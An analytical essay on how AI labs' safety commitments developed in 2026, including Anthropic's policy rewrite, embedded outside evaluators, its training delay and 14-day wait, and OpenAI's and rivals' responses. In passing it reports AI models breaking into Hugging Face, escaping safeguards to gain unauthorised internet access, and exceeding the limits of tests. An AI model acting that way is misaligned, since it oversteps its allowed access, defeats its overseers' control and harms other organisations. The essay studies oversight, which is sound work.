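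OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025, when it added its competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that until then, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. The change came ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so OpenAI can't have been copying Anthropic. OpenAI's change can't have started Anthropic's rewrite either, because Karnofsky was already pushing for the rewrite two months before OpenAI's change. The two companies seem to have felt the same competitive pressure at about the same time.

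OpenAI made several changes after February 2026, but it gave other reasons for them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave | Effect on its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Published its Frontier Governance Framework | New laws in California and the European Union | Kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation |
| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, with stricter monitoring of training | The Hugging Face break-in and a model with dangerous hacking ability | Tightened its practice, with the new text still to come |
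| 18 November | Explained its safeguards for each stage of a model's life | The need to manage risk from training to release | Described new rules on containment |
| 30 November | Proposed limits for all frontier developers | Cautious companies lose out if others don't follow similar standards | Made a proposal, not a binding promise |

The August announcement is the most informative, because OpenAI had a chance to weaken an inconvenient rule. It had found that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which its framework requires full safeguards even during development. It paused work on Astra and paused other training for about two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this finding and the Hugging Face incident had made the company's work on safeguards more urgent. OpenAI had not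 been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist told reporters, it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI was therefore becoming more careful six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which is evidence that OpenAI's caution didn't depend on Anthropic's promise. Anthropic's rewrite may still have had an effect, because an accident of this size could have outweighed a temptation to relax. The revised Preparedness Framework will be a better test. If OpenAI keeps a firm promise to stop at Critical, that would suggest the fear that it would follow Anthropic was mistaken, while turning the promise into an industry-wide recommendation would closely resemble Anthropic's change.

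By November, OpenAI's reasoning had come closer to Anthropic's. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. This is the if-then idea of 2023, turned into a shared rule so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI may have taken the argument from Anthropic, but it had also just been set back by a pause while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that same month.

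Some signs suggest that companies are publishing more about risk, as Williams and Freund hoped. thezvi has praised risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, for revealing things that embarrass the companies. But Williams and Freund note that Californian and European rules already require reports with much of the same information. If every developer starts publishing something like a Risk Report, the law will be the simplest explanation. If rivals voluntarily adopted roadmaps, that would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence.

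It is still unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed Anthropic in loosening their policies. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, soon enough after Anthropic's rewrite to have been a reaction to it, but it had already made parts of the framework depend on other developers the year before. xAI had little to drop, because its framework had no conditions for halting development. Meta, by contrast, had promised to stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk. Comparing each company's framework before and after February 2026 would show whether such promises survived, and the companies' stated reasons for any changes would help show whether Anthropic influenced them.

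## Did rivals follow Anthropic's pledges of late 2026?

Anthropic made two pledges in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Amodei announced that the company would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. OpenAI responded to both announcements within hours.

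A quick response may amount to very little. Saying that a competitor is right takes almost no effort. A specific promise gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but most of the burden comes from acting on it. OpenAI endorsed embedded evaluators, promised to have them, and then let some in on narrower terms than it had promised. On the training delay, it offered general agreement and proposals of its own.

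### The September pledge

Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would stay permanently, see as much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic made this commitment on its own, but Amodei also called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

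Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes him as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' and said it would have more to share soon, according to the Brazilian news report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026).

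When Altman named Amodei and adopted his measure, including the phrase "employee-like access", he gave the clearest public evidence of Anthropic's influence since 2023. No one at OpenAI had said that the RSP led the company to write its framework. A shared worry about safety would hardly explain why both companies promised the same kind of access on the same day, though it could have led both to invite outsiders in.

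### Who now works inside which company

Anthropic took 33 days to turn its pledge into an arrangement, and OpenAI took 65. Anthropic's arrangement, with METR, is described in a Reuters story published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce examines how well developers test their models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability.

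| Company | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
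| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture | Early-stage work on testing models | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
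| OpenAI | METR | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Under OpenAI's general protocol for publication |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic was initially reluctant to accept METR's terms. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open during the talks. It still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

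METR has since published a substantive finding, the November estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic because it had just called for slower development, but faster progress could also appeal to investors as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The case therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a finding that hurt its business.

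### Is OpenAI's version employee-like?

OpenAI's critics compared its November terms with Altman's September promise and found a large gap. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's Slack messages. An ordinary employee, by contrast, can ask a colleague what went wrong last week. Apollo's staff have to tell OpenAI if someone it hasn't approved contacts them, before they have a substantive conversation with that person.

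Apollo can also use an employee's warning as a lead, but it can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence, such as documents, establishes it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the members of the assessors' teams and the employees they may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own text supports part of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted to do a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave, but was assigned one reinforcement learning run, within which it can set its own priorities. A wider study of OpenAI's monitoring is still under negotiation.

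The most serious omission is a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the job Amodei had put first. None of the four assessments does this, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme as a first step with good evaluators, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all after Altman's promise. He says nobody had a good answer.

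OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Some of OpenAI's terms are better than the criticism suggests. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. SecureBio has less freedom at Anthropic, where it needs permission to publish. Anthropic's lead depends almost entirely on its arrangement with METR. thezvi thinks neither company has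 delivered fully employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect.

OpenAI had also given outside evaluators access before Anthropic made its pledge. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot review, from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept their devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

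Anthropic therefore did not introduce OpenAI to the idea of evaluators working on its premises. OpenAI had also published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May. Anthropic added a promise that the evaluators would stay permanently and publish freely. OpenAI has not matched the permanence, but Apollo's publication terms in November were better than METR's and Redwood's in the summer.

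Anthropic may have raised the standard here, and so may METR. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published its own proposal for private staff interviews and openness about redactions. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, METR had likewise supplied a template for the policies that both companies adopted.

### What else pushed the companies the same way

Amodei gave two reasons for his September proposal, and both applied to the whole industry. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and he cited accounts of this from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He urged all frontier developers to act as if they had caused it themselves. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had seen models go beyond the intended limits of a test.

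Employees added to the pressure with a letter in July and then resignations. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in the week of Amodei's essay and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leads, publicly supported him. A pledge that reassured staff was therefore useful to both Altman and Amodei, regardless of who made it first.

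By 16 September, four days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The cooperation therefore almost certainly began before the essay, and Altman may have known what Amodei was going to propose. If OpenAI and Anthropic had worked out the idea together, the same-day endorsement would look more like coordination than like one company following another. Lehane's remarks, as Kitson reports them, don't mention embedded evaluators.

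On 29 September, 17 days after the pledge, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government that includes independent assessments. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments supported its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise, and thezvi takes the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it. California had also just sued OpenAI over its safety record.

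The Accord didn't exist when Altman made his promise, so it can't explain why he made it. It may help explain why OpenAI acted on the promise, and why only in a weaker form. To satisfy the Accord, a company needs independent assessments, but it doesn't need to treat the assessors like employees.

But four other companies signed the same document, and none of them appears to have announced embedded evaluators. Similarly, seven companies faced the same British request in 2023, and only a few did much about it. OpenAI differed from the other signatories in that its chief executive had publicly promised to match Anthropic and its models had caused the summer's most notorious incident. The incident gave OpenAI a reason to accept scrutiny, and Anthropic's pledge probably influenced the form of that scrutiny.

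### The November delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it decided they needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

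InfoQ reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others. It had begun to train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted groups of computers, to make their weights harder to steal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

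Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research on better models was continuing during the delay and would win back some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If Anthropic's lead over its rivals were three months, a full six-week loss would halve it.

Investors did not seem worried. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption.

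Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses a different danger, that each new model will immediately help to build a better one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment that applies to each model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training ends, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but can use it for safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

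A 14-day wait matters more when the development cycle is shorter. If a company needs 90 days to get from one model to the next, the wait stretches the cycle to 104 days, about 16% longer. If automation cut those 90 days to ten, the same wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic relatively little now but would slow it much more if AI came to do most of the research, and the company can change the rule before that happens.

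### OpenAI's reply, and the question of who followed whom

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed that developers show their safeguards are sufficient at each new capability threshold. They also argued for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

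OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers calculate the log perplexity by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's figures, as InfoQ reports them, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a model that has helped solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct text rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

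OpenAI gave something up by publishing these figures, because they help competitors judge its progress. But Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that outsiders can't verify the figures, because the tests used OpenAI's private code. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure what models gain from reasoning step by step before they answer.

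The reply contained no new delay and no equivalent of the 14-day wait. Webtekno adds that the reply offered no way to enforce the limits and did not discuss government intervention, which was central to Amodei's essay. OpenAI had endorsed the general aim of slower and more careful frontier AI development but had not promised to match either of Anthropic's measures.

OpenAI was less of a follower than the speed of its reply suggests. Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a common yardstick on 22 November, eight days before the reply. He had also suggested that developers agree not to pass a chosen threshold until they could monitor their models better. OpenAI had described its own rules for containing models on 18 November. The reply came out on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT and a natural date for a statement about the future of AI. Amodei's essay may have affected when OpenAI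 published the reply and how it framed it, but most of the content already existed.

OpenAI had delayed training first, pausing in September. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes Anthropic's postponement as an echo of OpenAI's recent delays. But the companies' reasons differed. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Amodei says Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident, although the company had had less severe ones. A precautionary delay is a better example for rivals, because they can follow it without first having an accident, but the claim that Anthropic's delay was a precaution rests on the company's own account.

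OpenAI may also have led on assessing the risks of training and internal use, as Amodei's footnote about its work since the summer suggests, though he did not say that Anthropic got the idea from OpenAI. Anyone who counts Altman's September promise as evidence that Anthropic leads should also count the footnote as some evidence that OpenAI does.

In the days after 30 November, no rival appears to have announced a training delay in response. That is very little time to make such a decision, and a company might not disclose it immediately. Anthropic's own delay was under way before Amodei told anyone outside the company.

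### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers did much less in public.

| Company | Response to Amodei's September essay | Promise on outside assessment | Embedded evaluators | New training delay after 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman agreed and named Amodei | Employee-like access, then the Accord | Four limited programmes | None announced |
| Google DeepMind | Safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, already under way | The Accord | None announced | None announced |
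| Meta | No endorsement comparable to Altman's | The Accord | None announced | None announced |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its owner, wrote "Dario is right" | The Accord | None announced | None announced |

Musk gave no details, so his agreement committed xAI to nothing. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind followed Anthropic. It was cooperating with OpenAI and Anthropic by September, which suggests some interest in common standards, but it could have joined those talks without considering Anthropic's example. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for its own reasons.

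A promise of independent evaluations can also mean very different things in practice. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game if they wanted to, and he worries about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google too. Embedded evaluators partly address this because they can compare a company's report with its internal records, but so far the companies that outsiders trust least don't have them.

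### Does joint restraint protect the leaders?

Critics on social media accused Anthropic and OpenAI of taking the lead and then asking governments to stop others from catching up. David Sacks, who formerly led AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House, made the most specific accusation, which InfoQ reproduces. Amodei had written that the regulation he supports applies only or disproportionately to frontier companies. Sacks replied that the model bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. He estimated that today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

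Sacks also objected that the bill counts all the computing power used to train a model, including later training. On his reading, a small company that adapted a free model trained with 10²⁵ operations would face the same audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators as Anthropic. A company with one family of models and billions in revenue can absorb these costs much more easily than one that makes many small, specialised models.

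If Sacks has described the definition correctly, he has a good argument for a higher threshold. His argument against the pledges themselves is weaker, because Anthropic's delay places no burden on smaller companies and gives them time to catch up, as does a limit on capability that only the leaders have reached. The fixed costs of compliance would be the main protection for large companies, and a law could reduce those costs by exempting smaller developers.

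An agreement between competitors to slow down also raises an antitrust problem, because antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Lehane said that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first. Kitson reports that a bill before Congress would allow companies to share information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, but that is much narrower than an agreement on the pace of development. Amodei has conceded that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A company that matches a competitor's public pledge without any agreement faces less legal risk, which gives leading by example a practical advantage over negotiation.

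### How this compares with 2023

| | RSP, 2023 | Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Training delay and 14-day wait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first response | Promised a framework within 37 days | Promised the same access that day | Published its own proposals that day |
| OpenAI's later action | Framework after 90 days | Four limited programmes after 65 days | No matching measure announced |
| Main cost of matching Anthropic | Writing the policy, then possible limits on future models | Possible leaks and embarrassing findings | At least six weeks' delay, and slower use of new models |
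| What outsiders can check | The published text | Evaluators' reports and their accounts of what they couldn't see | Very little without help from evaluators |

OpenAI answered faster in 2026, but its first response, in September, was a post on X, which takes minutes to write, while a safety framework takes months. Measured from Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's first substantial action, the difference is only 25 days. The companies also knew each other's plans better by 2026, and the summer's incidents had made a quick answer more valuable to OpenAI.

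OpenAI followed Anthropic least on the pledges that would have restricted it most. It let evaluators in but restricted their conversations and left out the check on its own commitments, and it adopted neither the delay nor the wait. The later safety frameworks similarly tended to leave out the promises most likely to hold up a product. OpenAI's pause in September is an important exception because it was probably at least as disruptive as Anthropic's delay, though it wasn't a response to Anthropic.

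Outsiders can judge the evaluator pledge better than most promises from 2023, because Apollo and METR can say publicly when a company withholds something. The training delay is much harder to check. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception.

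METR may be able to settle the matter, since it has six people inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. They could look for evidence that the company had planned to begin pretraining in November, and later check whether it keeps new models out of capabilities research for 14 days. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment about pace. METR's agreed assignment at OpenAI covers only one training run, so Anthropic would have no comparable way to know whether its closest competitor had also slowed.
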